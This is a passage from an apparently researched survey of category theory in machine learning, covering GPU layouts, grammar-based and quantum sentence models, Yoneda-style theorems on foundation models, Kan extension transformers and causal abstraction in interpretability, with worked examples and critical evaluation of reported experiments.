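*Categorical Foundations for CuTe Layouts* (2026), which Colfax Research first released in 2025, applies category theory to the arrangement of data in GPU memory. This memory is a single long row of positions, so a program needs a rule for where to put each entry of an array. CuTe, part of NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, describes such a rule as a layout, which gives the length of each axis and its stride, the distance in memory between neighbouring entries along that axis. For a table with two rows and three columns and strides of 3 and 1, entry (i, j) goes to position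 3i + j. The paper represents a large class of layouts by arrows in a category, proves that operations on the arrows match CuTe's own operations, and includes a Python implementation. Its contribution is a firmer foundation for a tool that programmers already use. It could also help extend neural circuit diagrams, to which Abbott and Zardini want to add CUTLASS layouts.

### Automatic kernel generation

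Abbott and Zardini ultimately want software that automatically turns a description of a model into fast GPU code, but they had not demonstrated this as of April 2026. Abbott and colleagues wrote FlashSign by hand in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, guided by a diagram. They also had to add padding at the end of each row of data, an important optimisation that the diagrams could not represent. Without it, the data layout would have cut the speed of the chip's shared memory by 75%. They acknowledged that the method still relied on "human visual interpretation".

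The data structures in *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* let software read the diagrams, which removes one obstacle. But the compiler produces ordinary PyTorch modules and does not derive new kernels. Abbott and Zardini describe automatic kernel derivation as the most valuable feature they could add, but leave it to future work.

Other researchers have automated part of the task without these diagrams. According to *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025), a tool called FlexAttention compiles a fused attention kernel from a user's rule for masking scores, with speed-ups similar to those of hand-written kernels. FlexAttention builds on FlashAttention's method, whereas Abbott and Zardini want to derive such methods from a description of the model. To show an advantage, their software would have to produce a competitive kernel for an operation that existing compilers handle badly.

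## String diagrams for the meaning of sentences

The diagrams for attention show how a transformer processes text, but they don't represent the text's grammar. An older line of research uses a separate diagram for each sentence, based on its grammar, to calculate the sentence's meaning.

In the 2000s, computational linguists had two main ways to represent meaning. Logical methods combine words according to grammar, but they only represent whether a sentence is true or false and don't measure how similar two meanings are. Distributional methods describe each word by the words that appear near it. If "dog" occurs near "eat" six times in some text, near "sleep" five times and near "run" seven times, its vector is (6, 5, 7). Words with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings, but it is unclear how to combine the vectors into a sentence. Adding them, for example, gives "the dog bit the man"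 the same meaning as "the man bit the dog". *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) combined the two methods in a model now known as DisCoCat (short for "distributional compositional categorical").

### From grammar to arithmetic

DisCoCat uses Joachim Lambek's pregroup grammar, which gives every word a type. A noun has type n and a complete sentence has type s. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it needs a noun on each side to make a sentence. There are two rules for simplifying a row of types: n nʳ cancels, and so does nˡ n. The types for "Alice loves Bob" are

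n (nʳ s nˡ) n,

which simplify to s, so the sentence is grammatical. The types for "Alice Bob loves" simplify only to n s nˡ, so it is not.

In the string diagram for "Alice loves Bob", each word is a box with one wire for each part of its type. Alice and Bob have one wire each, and "loves" has three. A curved wire, called a cup, joins Alice to the verb's left wire, and another joins Bob to its right wire. The verb's middle wire, s, stays unconnected and carries the meaning of the sentence.

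A monoidal category in which wires can bend like this is called compact closed. Pregroups and vector spaces with linear maps are both examples, so the same diagram can describe both a parse and a calculation. Coecke and colleagues paired each vector space with a grammatical type, while later papers, such as *QNLP in Practice* (Lorenz, Pearson and colleagues, 2021), use a functor to translate grammar into vector spaces. The functor turns each word into a tensor, an array of numbers with one axis for each wire, and each cup into an instruction to multiply matching entries and add the results.

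For example, suppose the s wire carries a single number that scores how true the sentence is. The verb is then a matrix, with rows for the subject and columns for the object. Let Alice be (1, 0), let Bob be (0, 1), and let "loves" be the matrix L with rows (0, 0.9) and (0.1, 0). If the subject is a and the object is b, the score is

sum over i and j of aᵢ Lᵢⱼ bⱼ.

For "Alice loves Bob", Alice's vector selects the first row and Bob's selects its second entry, so the score is 0.9. For "Bob loves Alice", the same calculation selects the first entry of the second row, 0.1. If Carol's vector is (0.8, 0.2), close to Alice's, "Carol loves Bob" scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The grammar distinguishes the subject from the object, and the vectors let the model extend information about Alice to someone similar.

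Every sentence gets a meaning in the same space, whatever its length or grammar, so one can compare any two sentences. Some earlier proposals took the tensor product of all the word vectors, which gives longer sentences vectors with more dimensions, so one can't compare sentences of different lengths.

Category theory led directly to DisCoCat, a new algorithm, through the structure that pregroups and vector spaces share. Researchers could have found the formula for a transitive sentence without category theory, since logicians had long treated verbs as functions of their subjects and objects. Also in 2010, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli represented adjectives as matrices learned from text, without using category theory. The advantage of the categorical version is that a single rule covers every sentence the grammar can parse.

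### Learning verbs from text

The functor fixes the shape of each tensor but not the numbers in it. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, learned these numbers from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Each time a given transitive verb occurs, their method multiplies every entry of the subject's vector by every entry of the object's, and the sum of the resulting matrices is that verb's tensor.

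In their example, "show" occurs twice, in "table show result" and "map show location". The "room" entry is 27 in the vector for "table" and 7.4 in the vector for "map". The "scientific" entry is 13 in the vector for "result" and 6.1 in the vector for "location". The entry in row "room" and column "scientific" of the verb's matrix is therefore 27 × 13 + 7.4 × 6.1, or about 396.

Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh tested the model on choosing the right sense of an ambiguous verb, such as whether "draw" means "sketch" or "attract". The model matched its competitors on sentences without an object and beat them on sentences with one. One would expect this pattern if grammar helps, but they thought that showing the benefit with statistical significance would need a different kind of experiment.

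### Sentences as quantum circuits

If nouns and sentences both have 100 dimensions, a transitive verb needs a million numbers. This size is one reason for the interest in quantum computers. The state of q quantum bits, or qubits, is a list of 2^q complex numbers, so 20 qubits correspond to about a million. Quantum systems also combine by the tensor product. DisCoCat combines words the same way because it grew out of Coecke's earlier work on diagrams for quantum theory.

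*How to make qubits speak* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge Quantum Computing (now part of Quantinuum), calls the model "quantum-native" because simulating it on an ordinary computer would take exponential computing resources. It also calls the approach more "meaning-aware" than deep learning. The quantum computer's advantage is limited, however, because measuring 20 qubits gives only 20 random bits, not the roughly one million numbers that describe their state, so one has to run the circuit many times to estimate even a few probabilities.

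Dimitri Kartsaklis and colleagues released lambeq, a Python toolkit for such models, in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. A statistical parser finds the most likely grammatical structure of the sentence. *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (2025) explains that the parser scores a structure by multiplying the probabilities of the categories it gives to the words.
2. The software converts the structure into a string diagram and simplifies it.
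3. A template called an ansatz turns the diagram into a quantum circuit, with qubits for the wires and adjustable gates for the words.
4. Training adjusts the gates until the circuit gives the right answers.

The first experiment on a quantum computer used only 16 short sentences. Lorenz and colleagues followed it with two larger tasks on an IBM machine. In one, the model had to sort 130 computer-generated sentences by topic, half about food and half about information technology. In the other, which used 105 noun phrases, it had to tell phrases like "device that measures heat" from phrases like "device that engineers use". Lorenz and colleagues considered the results good "given the size of the datasets" and said they were not trying to show an advantage over ordinary computers, which they believed was not yet possible.

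*A gentle introduction to Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2022), a master's thesis, replicated early experiments and raised concerns about whether the model would generalize and scale. One obstacle is post-selection. A cup becomes a measurement, and only the runs with a particular outcome count. In one of Lorenz and colleagues' circuits, four of the five qubits must return 0. If each did so independently half the time, one run in 16 would count. With 40 such qubits, about one in a trillion would. *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024) notes that nobody has proved a lower limit on the chance of success, so the method may take exponential time in the worst case.

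Other teams have also used lambeq on a small scale. Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Frontiers of QNLP Beyond English*, used it to classify the sentiment of Hindi sentences but had to parse them by hand. *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) used simulated quantum circuits. *Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware* (2025), which takes a different approach, describes earlier quantum language work as typically limited to shallow circuits, small tasks or simulators.

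### Text circuits

DisCoCat gives each sentence a meaning but has no way to chain sentences into a text. *The Mathematics of Text Structure* (2019) introduced a successor, DisCoCirc, which treats a text as a process that changes the state of its characters. Each person or object has a wire that runs through the whole text, and each verb is a box on the wires of the nouns it involves. In "Alice walks north. Bob follows Alice", the first sentence puts a box on Alice's wire, and the second puts a box across Alice's and Bob's wires.

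DisCoCirc represents words that modify other words as frames, which are boxes with holes. In "Alice moved to the park", for example, the box for "moved" fits inside the frame for "to". Text circuits leave out word order and other conventions of a particular language. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) covers text circuits for English and Urdu and discusses the suggestion that this makes them partly independent of language.

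To answer a yes-or-no question, the model turns it into two statements, one for each answer. It measures how much the circuit for each statement overlaps with the circuit for the story, and chooses the statement with the greater overlap.

### From short stories to long ones

If a model learns the right meaning for each word, it should be able to understand texts longer than any in its training data. Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, tested this with artificial stories in which characters walk, turn and follow one another. For each story, the model has to determine whether two of the characters are going in the same direction.

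In the simpler version, characters walk only north or south. Duneau and colleagues trained the model on about 390 stories with two to eight characters, using one qubit for each character and some extra qubits for "follows". They trained it on an ordinary computer, which can easily simulate small circuits. Using small circuits also avoids a common problem with large quantum circuits, whose gradients can become too small to guide training.

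They then ran 369 longer stories, with 9 to 30 characters, on Quantinuum's H1-1 quantum computer. H1-1 has only 20 qubits, but reusing qubits let them run circuits that originally needed up to 108. Accuracy didn't drop significantly as the number of characters grew. The table compares the model, in exact simulation, with three baselines. All scores except the 100% are approximate, and guessing would give 50%.

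| Model | Two directions, training stories | Two directions, 9–20 characters | Four directions, training stories | Four directions, 9–20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoCirc | 100% | 100% | above 80% | above 80% |
| Transformer | 66% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| LSTM | 68% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-4 (not trained on the stories) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These results show that DisCoCirc can generalise to longer texts, but they are weak evidence that it does so better than other models. The transformer and LSTM never mastered the short stories, so they had little to generalise. They also had to learn 30 names from a few hundred examples, while the DisCoCirc model used a single word, "person", and told characters apart by their wires. Its designers also built in some of the meanings. For example, they defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around", and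 made turning right the reverse of turning left. They gave GPT-4 the stories in batches of 50. They acknowledge that "there is no fair direct comparison" between the quantum and classical models.

Duneau and colleagues used the stories with 9 to 20 characters to choose the final model, so those stories were not a fully independent test. In a separate check, five models all scored 100% on the short stories, but one did worse on the longer ones. The stories with more than 20 characters are a more independent test.

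The experiment also does little to show that language needs quantum computers, because the two-direction task is easy for an ordinary computer. A short program could store one bit for each character, flip it for "turns around" and copy it for "follows", and this would work for any number of characters. Duneau and colleagues estimate that the computing resources needed to simulate their circuits exactly grow exponentially with the number of characters, but the task can be solved without simulating the circuits.

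### Inspecting the trained model

The strongest evidence for DisCoCirc concerns interpretability. Under Tull and colleagues' general framework for explaining models, DisCoCirc is interpretable because people can give a meaning to each of its parts. Duneau and colleagues tested whether the parts had the expected meanings after training.

One can picture a qubit's state as a point on or inside a sphere. In the two-direction model, north and south were near opposite poles, and "turns around" rotated the sphere by about 180 degrees. Each rotation was slightly off, and the errors added up. After 30 turns, a character should face the original direction, but the model's result resembled that of a single turn. "Follows" pushed the state back towards a pole, which removed the error if there had been no more than about 15 turns in a row. Inspecting the model therefore explained why it worked and predicted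 stories on which it would fail.

It revealed a more serious problem in the four-direction model, which had merged north with west and south with east. The model still scored above 80% because few stories ended with the two characters at right angles. To confirm this, Duneau and colleagues added a sentence to the end of each story. Adding a left or right turn lowered overall accuracy, while adding "follows" raised it to 100%. Test scores alone would have suggested that the model had learned all four directions.

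### Quantum circuits and neural networks

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, made a fairer comparison by applying two functors to the same text circuits. One turns each box into a quantum circuit, and the other turns it into a small neural network. The stories came from an extended version of a task in bAbI, a set of simple reading tests. In them, people move between rooms and pick up or drop objects, and the questions have the form "Is Bill in the kitchen?" The vocabulary has about 40 words. Duneau simulated all the quantum circuits on ordinary computers.

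The tests covered several kinds of generalisation. Productivity means handling longer stories, substitutivity means handling synonyms, and systematicity means handling new combinations of familiar words. Duneau scored each model by

(1 − 2 × drop in accuracy) × training accuracy,

where the drop is from the training stories to the test stories. For example, a model with 95% accuracy in training and 75% on the test would score 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

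| Test | Quantum models | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, accuracy was about 90–97% in training but only 70–80% on the test stories. A compositional structure therefore doesn't guarantee good generalisation. The functor ensures that the model builds its answer from the meanings of the words, but training can give the words the wrong meanings.

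Duneau also tried giving wrong answers for some of the training stories. The quantum model still learned the underlying rule when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, while the neural model showed no clear pattern. The neural models also needed much more tuning. Both results favour the quantum models, but Duneau calls the comparison preliminary, and it didn't include a transformer.

Duneau inspected one of the quantum models and could again explain its mistakes. The model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" The two questions often have the same answer in short stories, but in longer ones someone else is more likely to be in the park. This time Duneau compared fragments of the circuit, such as the one for a person making a single move, instead of picturing each box on a sphere. This method gives a less detailed explanation but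 can work for larger boxes and for neural networks.

### Grammar and large language models

Quantinuum's *Compositional Intelligence* page lists interpretability, efficient training and generalisation among the benefits of compositional models. The experimental evidence is strongest for interpretability and mixed for generalisation. The experiments don't establish that compositional models train more efficiently than an ordinary language model.

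The developers also have a mathematical argument for quantum hardware. Duneau and colleagues cite a theorem that any model with the same abstract structure as pregroup grammar must combine spaces in a way analogous to the tensor product, as quantum systems do. But ordinary computers can calculate tensor products if the spaces are small enough. The neural version of DisCoCirc puts its vectors side by side instead, and it did as well as the quantum version on two of the three tests in the table.

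The main objection to this approach is that large language models learn from text without a parser or a grammar and now handle far harder material than these stories. GPT-4's scores from April 2024 are a poor guide to current models. The models behind Symbolica's puzzle-solving agents, for example, can write and run their own programs, and tracking a character's direction takes only a few lines of code. Category theorists can study such models without adding grammar to them, for instance by building a category of texts from a model's probabilities.

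Advocates of DisCoCirc can reply that a large language model has no labelled parts to check in this way. Such parts are a real advantage, but the models they have inspected are tiny, and they prepared the diagrams specially for each task. Duneau also accepts that English is probably not fully compositional, because of idioms and meanings that depend on context, and limits the claims to a simple fragment of it. Duneau and colleagues planned to train on larger, real-world texts with an automatic parser, which would test whether the parts of the model remain as easy to understand.

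## Theorems about what foundation models can represent

Large language models learn only which words follow which texts, and it is not obvious how a model could learn what the texts mean from these relations. The Yoneda lemma, a central result of category theory, makes this seem less puzzling. Several researchers have used it in theories of foundation models, the large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks.

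### The Yoneda lemma

For each object X in a category, the functor Hom(X, −) sends every object Y to Hom(X, Y), the set of arrows from X to Y. By the Yoneda lemma, for any functor F from the category to sets, the natural transformations from Hom(X, −) to F correspond exactly to the elements of F(X). So if Hom(X, −) and Hom(Y, −) are isomorphic, then X and Y are isomorphic, meaning that there are arrows between them in both directions that undo each other. An object's relations to all the other objects therefore determine it up to isomorphism.

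For example, let the objects be texts, with an arrow from x to y if y contains x. Suppose every text that contains x also contains y, and vice versa. Since x contains itself, it must also contain y. Likewise, y contains x, so they are the same text. The general proof uses the identity arrow where this one uses the fact that x contains itself.

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, connect the Yoneda lemma with the idea behind distributional methods, that expressions used in similar ways have similar meanings. As a first approximation, they treat the meaning of "red" as the collection of all texts that contain it, such as "red firetruck" and "bright red ruby". But the lemma is about exact relations, so it doesn't imply that texts with similar relations are similar, which is what a model trained on limited data would need.

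### Yuan's theorems on prompting and fine-tuning

In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) asks whether a model with unlimited data, size and computing power could solve every task. Yuan later describes the unlimited resources as rhetorical. The real assumption is that the model is ideal, meaning it perfectly solves the task it was trained on, such as predicting the next token.

In Yuan's framework, the training task defines a category. The objects are inputs, and the arrows are the relations between inputs that the model learns. Any new task is a functor T from this category to sets, and a model solves the task if its output for every input X is isomorphic to T(X).

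Prompting leaves the model unchanged and supplies a prompt P along with the input X. Yuan defines the output as Hom(P, X) and proves that some prompt solves a task T if and only if T is representable, meaning that T is isomorphic to Hom(P, −) for some P.

Yuan's example is an image model that learns only to recognise how many quarter turns separate two copies of a picture. When the prompt is a picture, the model outputs the quarter turns that would make it match the input, if there are any. The training task therefore doesn't guarantee that any prompt will make the model sort images by content. Yuan accepts that a real network may learn more than its training task requires, so successfully prompting such a model to recognise dogs would not refute the theorem.

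Most of the conclusion follows directly from the definitions. If the output is Hom(P, X), then prompts can solve exactly the tasks of the form Hom(P, −), which are called "representable". The proof uses the Yoneda lemma only to rewrite Hom(P, X) in an equivalent form.

For language models, Yuan adapts the theorem so that the model receives the prompt followed by the input. In the current version of Yuan's language category, there is at most one arrow between two texts, so the output for a prompt and input is always a set with one element. Two sets are isomorphic whenever they have the same number of elements, whatever those elements are. Taken literally, the theorem then implies that every prompt solves every task that has exactly one correct output per input. For example, the prompt "repeat the following sentence:" would solve the task of counting words, even though for "hello" the model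 will answer "hello" and the right answer is "1". Yuan's category for models that learn by comparing images has exactly one arrow between any two images, which makes all images isomorphic.

One could repair this by comparing the labels on the arrows, which in the language category are probability distributions over future text. The theorem would then be that a prompt works if the model continues correctly after it, which is true but doesn't help predict which tasks have such a prompt.

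Fine-tuning trains an additional network on top of the unchanged model. Yuan proves that, with enough resources, this can solve any task in the framework. Yuan treats inputs with the same internal representation as a single object, so the representation always determines the answer. Some function therefore turns representations into answers, and Yuan assumes that fine-tuning learns it perfectly. Yuan calls the result a "raw upper bound" and notes that people usually fine-tune with small networks.

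Another theorem is meant to explain how image models can handle an "avocado chair" that appears nowhere in their training data. It assumes that the model correctly matches every text in the category, including "avocado chair", with its image, so this conclusion is also largely assumed.

Yuan points out that the theorems also apply to small datasets, such as one of 100,000 sentences, for which training an ideal model is feasible. Such datasets would be a natural place to test the theorems, but the paper reports no experiments.

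### Texts with probabilities on the arrows

In an enriched category, each pair of objects has a number or some other structure instead of a set of arrows. Bradley and colleagues had already applied this idea to language, assigning each pair of texts x and y the probability π(y|x) that x continues as y, which is 0 if y does not contain x. Unlike the grammar-based sentence models, this category needs no parser.

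Composition means multiplying probabilities. If "the red" continues as "the red fire" with probability 0.2, and "the red fire" continues as "the red fire engine" with probability 0.5, then "the red" continues as "the red fire engine" with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Language models assign probabilities to longer continuations this way, so the law always holds along a chain of continuations.

For texts that don't form a chain, the product can be too small. "The red fire" can't continue as "the red rose", so going through it gives 0, although "the red" can continue as "the red rose". Bradley and colleagues state that the two sides are equal for all texts, which is a slip. The definition of an enriched category requires only that

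π(y|x) × π(z|y) ≤ π(z|x).

Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) state this correctly in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*. They also construct the category from a model's next-token probabilities, accounting for its end-of-text token and maximum length. They prove that the probabilities of all complete outputs for a given prompt add up to 1.

Bradley and colleagues define the meaning of a text x as the function that sends each text y to π(y|x). Operations that resemble "and", "or" and "implies" combine these functions. In the version without probabilities, for example, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains both "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue".

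The theory includes a measure of how far one meaning fits inside another. But by the enriched Yoneda lemma, the value for two texts is only the probability that the first continues as the second. "The film was good" and "The movie was good" score 0 because neither is a continuation of the other.

*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager et al., 2023) avoids this problem by comparing two sentences only by what comes after them. The method samples continuations of both sentences and measures how much the probability the model gives each continuation depends on which sentence came before it. A good approximation needs only 10 to 20 samples per sentence. On standard tests of sentence similarity, the method beat others that used the same models without special prompts or extra training. It could also help determine which of two sentences implies the other.

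These experiments are good evidence that a trained model's continuations carry information about meaning. They are weaker evidence for the categorical theory, because Liu and colleagues trace their method to linguistics and automata theory. Liu and colleagues describe the work of Bradley and colleagues as closely related but "purely theoretical".

### The magnitude of a category of texts

Bradley and Vigneaux also turn probabilities into distances by defining the distance from x to y as −ln π(y|x). In the fire engine example, the two steps have lengths 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 2.30, the distance for the whole continuation. They then calculate the magnitude of the resulting space, which is a kind of effective size:

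1. Make a square matrix with a row and a column for every text. The entry for x and y is π(y|x)ᵗ, where t is a positive number that rescales the distances.
2. Invert the matrix.
3. Add up all the entries of the inverse.

If no text could continue as any other, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the magnitude would be the number of texts. For a language model, Bradley and Vigneaux prove that the magnitude is

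(number of possible outputs) + sum over unfinished texts x of (1 − Σₐ p(a|x)ᵗ),

where p(a|x) is the probability that the next token is a. Apart from a factor of t − 1, the expression in brackets is the Tsallis entropy, a measure of uncertainty used in physics. At t = 1, the rate at which the magnitude changes with t is the sum of the more familiar Shannon entropies, −Σₐ p(a|x) ln p(a|x).

Suppose a model produces one of two outputs, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and then stops. At t = 2, its magnitude is 2 + 1 − (0.04 + 0.64) = 2.32. If the outputs were equally likely, the magnitude would be 2.5, and if one were certain, it would be 2. At t = 1, the magnitude is 2 whatever the probabilities, and the original model's magnitude is changing at a rate of about 0.50.

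This theorem is new, and it probably would not exist without category theory, since there was little other reason to calculate this quantity. It describes something measurable about any trained model, but Bradley and Vigneaux do not measure the magnitude of one. The sum has a term for every possible prompt, which is far too many to add up for a realistic model. It also gives a sensible prompt no more weight than a string of random tokens, so it is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

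Bradley and Vigneaux note a link with perplexity, the standard score for language models, where lower is better. If a model assigns probability π to a text of n tokens, the perplexity is π^(−1/n). The two-token continuation "fire engine" has probability 0.1, so its perplexity is 0.1^(−1/2), or about 3.2, as if the model were choosing among about three equally likely tokens at each step. The categorical account restates this score without changing how it is calculated.

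*Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models* (2024) develops the geometry of similar distances between texts. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) builds a theory of AI agents' identity on Bradley and colleagues' category, but the step from texts to agents is a conjecture.

### Kan extension transformers

*Rethinking AI* (Mahadevan, 2026) proposes that machine learning should extend functors instead of approximating functions. Suppose a functor assigns values to the objects of a small category, and another functor places that category in a larger one. The left Kan extension assigns values throughout the larger category, and any other extension of the original functor factors through it uniquely. Under suitable conditions, each new value is a combination of the known values, weighted by the arrows from the known objects.

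This looks like attention, which also takes a weighted average. *Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026) adds a layer that also averages over pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the quadratic version, each token can draw on every earlier pair. In the incidence version, each token uses only the pair it forms with the token before it, which takes much less computation.

A layer computes a true Kan extension only if its weights come from the arrows of a suitable category, and learned attention weights generally do not. Mahadevan's paper therefore calls such layers "Kan-style", and the uniqueness property of true Kan extensions does not apply to them. This is a more careful description than in Mahadevan's ICML 2026 tutorial, which called Kan extensions "a universal solution to ML".

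The table gives perplexities on three collections of text. The geometric transformer is a simpler model that mixes each token's features with those of its neighbours.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 124.47 | 163.92 | 232.52 |
| Geometric transformer | 127.17 | 157.74 | 215.69 |
| Kan extension transformer, quadratic | 133.37 | 156.42 | 210.30 |
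| Kan extension transformer, incidence | 137.19 | 161.12 | 213.76 |

The quadratic version was about 10% better than the ordinary transformer on WikiText-103 but 7% worse on Penn Treebank. Its lead over the geometric transformer was at most 2.5%. These results are weak evidence, because the models had only two layers and Mahadevan trained each once, for 5,000 steps. The quadratic version also adds a second attention-like step, so some of its gain may come from extra capacity. Other researchers had already built attention over pairs and larger groups, including simplicial attention networks in 2022, so the design did not require Kan extensions.

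Gains were much larger when the added layer received the model's own guesses about the next token. The quadratic version's perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 133 to 31, and the geometric transformer's fell to 1.05, which is almost perfect prediction. But a guess made later in the text can depend on the word being predicted at an earlier position, so the answer can leak backwards. The current version of the paper corrects its earlier account and no longer treats these scores as ordinary language modelling. When a geometric transformer used only guesses from earlier positions, its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 159.8, slightly worse than the 157.7 it reached without them.

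### Diagrammatic backpropagation

Mahadevan's other proposal, diagrammatic backpropagation, changes the loss. If a diagram has two paths from one object to another, the method sends the same features along both and penalises the squared distance between the results. For example, if the direct path gives 5 and a path through a third object gives 3, the penalty is 4. The total loss sums these penalties over the triangles and squares in the diagram.

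Backpropagation can minimise this loss like any other, so the method doesn't replace it, despite its name. The penalty encourages the paths to agree but doesn't guarantee it. A network can also make the penalty zero by sending every input to zero, so the penalty needs to be combined with a loss that rewards correct answers. The idea is close to cycle consistency, popularised in 2017 by the image model CycleGAN, whose training penalises the difference between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip through two networks.

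The proposal makes the testable prediction that adding the penalty should help a model learn problems with known constraints. The tutorial's evidence includes a course project by Yuting Zhang on 4 by 4 Sudoku, in which the method was eight times as fast as a baseline transformer. But there are only 288 completed 4 by 4 grids, few enough for a short program to check them all. A more convincing test would use full-sized puzzles and compare the method with other ways of adding the same constraints to the loss.

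## Causal abstraction as a natural transformation

Diagrammatic backpropagation trains a network to respect a given diagram. Interpretability researchers instead start with a trained network and want to know which diagram describes it. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. Correct answers don't establish this, since there are other ways to add three numbers.

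Causal abstraction is a way to test such claims by changing values inside the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2025), without using category theory. They argue that causal abstraction is the best way to understand every method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

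A causal model consists of variables, a directed graph without cycles, and a mechanism for every variable that isn't an input. The mechanism determines the variable's value, or the probability of each value, from its parents, the variables with arrows leading to it. The adding algorithm is a causal model with inputs a, b and c, and mechanisms for S and the output. A neural network is also a causal model, with its neurons as variables.

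An intervention replaces a mechanism. For example, do(S = 4) sets S to 4 regardless of a and b. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on another input, so the variable only takes values that the model can produce.

Suppose the network has a hidden neuron h = 2(a + b) and returns h/2 + c. To compare the network with the algorithm, we need a translation τ from values of h to values of S. Here τ(h) = h/2.

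1. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm computes S = 3 and the network computes h = 6. Both return 6.
2. On another input with a = 4 and b = 0, S is 4 and h is 8.
3. Putting these values into the first run gives 4 + 3 = 7 in the algorithm and 8/2 + 3 = 7 in the network.

The same thing happens for every choice of inputs, so the algorithm passes the test. Suppose a second network also computes h but never uses it, and instead adds a, b and c directly. Its answers are always right, and anyone inspecting h could read off S perfectly. But it still returns 6 after the swap, so it fails the test, which checks whether a network uses the information it contains.

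Causal abstraction has stricter and looser versions. In a constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, each high-level variable has its own set of neurons, and the sets don't overlap. The two models must agree no matter which variables one sets or to what values. An interchange abstraction requires agreement only when the variables are set to values that the network produces. If a, b and c are whole numbers, h is always even, so a network that returned nonsense for odd values of h would fail the constructive test but pass the interchange test.

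### Markov categories

Mechanisms can involve chance, so category theorists usually describe causal models with Markov categories, which Tobias Fritz developed as a foundation for probability theory. A Markov category is a monoidal category in which one can copy or discard any wire, and in which running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. In the main example, the objects are finite sets and the arrows are tables of probabilities, where f(y|x) is the probability of y given x. Chaining two tables means adding up over the values in between:

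(g∘f)(z|x) = sum over y of g(z|y) f(y|x).

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bell rings with probability 0.5 after heads and 0.25 after tails. The bell rings with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

An arrow is deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running the arrow on each copy. Random operations such as dropout don't meet this condition.

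A causal model is a compositional model with a box for each mechanism and a functor that assigns each box its table. To intervene on a variable S, one removes the box for S and leaves its wire open as a new input. This represents the intervention without choosing a value. Feeding 4 into the open wire gives do(S = 4).

Category theory can also represent a whole causal model as one arrow between probability spaces, instead of a diagram with a box for each mechanism. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) does this by defining a causal model as a functor from a category with two objects and a single arrow between them.

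### Abstractions between queries

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives each model a set of queries, the questions people want to use it to answer. One query in the example is "what is the output for a given S?" Each query has a meaning in the model, such as a function or a table of probabilities, and these meanings form a functor.

In what Lorenz and Tull call a downward abstraction, another functor, π, sends each high-level query Q to a low-level query π(Q). The translations τ must be deterministic and must reach every high-level value. They must also form a natural transformation, so that

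τ∘L(π(Q)) = H(Q)∘τ,

where L and H give the meanings of queries in the low-level and high-level models. If Q sets S and asks for the output, π(Q) sets h instead. On the left, the network turns h and c into h/2 + c. On the right, τ turns h into h/2, and the algorithm adds c. The two sides are equal for all h and c, which covers every swap at once.

An upward abstraction maps specific interventions, such as do(h = 8), from the low level to the high level. It has to run in this direction because several low-level interventions can correspond to the same high-level one. In Lorenz and Tull's example, the high-level model divides 99 voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group. Setting one group's count to 1 corresponds to 33 different low-level interventions, one for each voter who could have cast the one yes vote.

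Filling in specific values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. Earlier definitions usually appeared in upward form, but Lorenz and Tull show that most of them come from downward abstractions, which they consider more fundamental.

| Definition | What the two models must agree on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | A chosen set of specific interventions | Upward |
| Constructive abstraction | The effect of setting any variables to any values | Downward |
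| Interchange abstraction | The effect of swapping in values from other inputs | Downward |
| Counterfactual abstraction | What would have happened under several interventions, given the same background conditions | Downward |
| Distributed abstraction | Interventions on the network after re-encoding its variables | Upward |

The last row matters most for neural networks, which often spread a concept over many neurons. Suppose two neurons hold u = S + c and v = S − c, and the network returns u. Neither neuron represents S, but their average does. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S and c are both 3, so u is 6 and v is 0. Replacing S by 4 while keeping c fixed changes u to 7 and v to 1, so the network returns 7, as the algorithm does. Geiger and colleagues had already used interventions of this kind. Lorenz and Tull formally define the corresponding abstraction as an invertible re-encoding followed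 by an ordinary abstraction.

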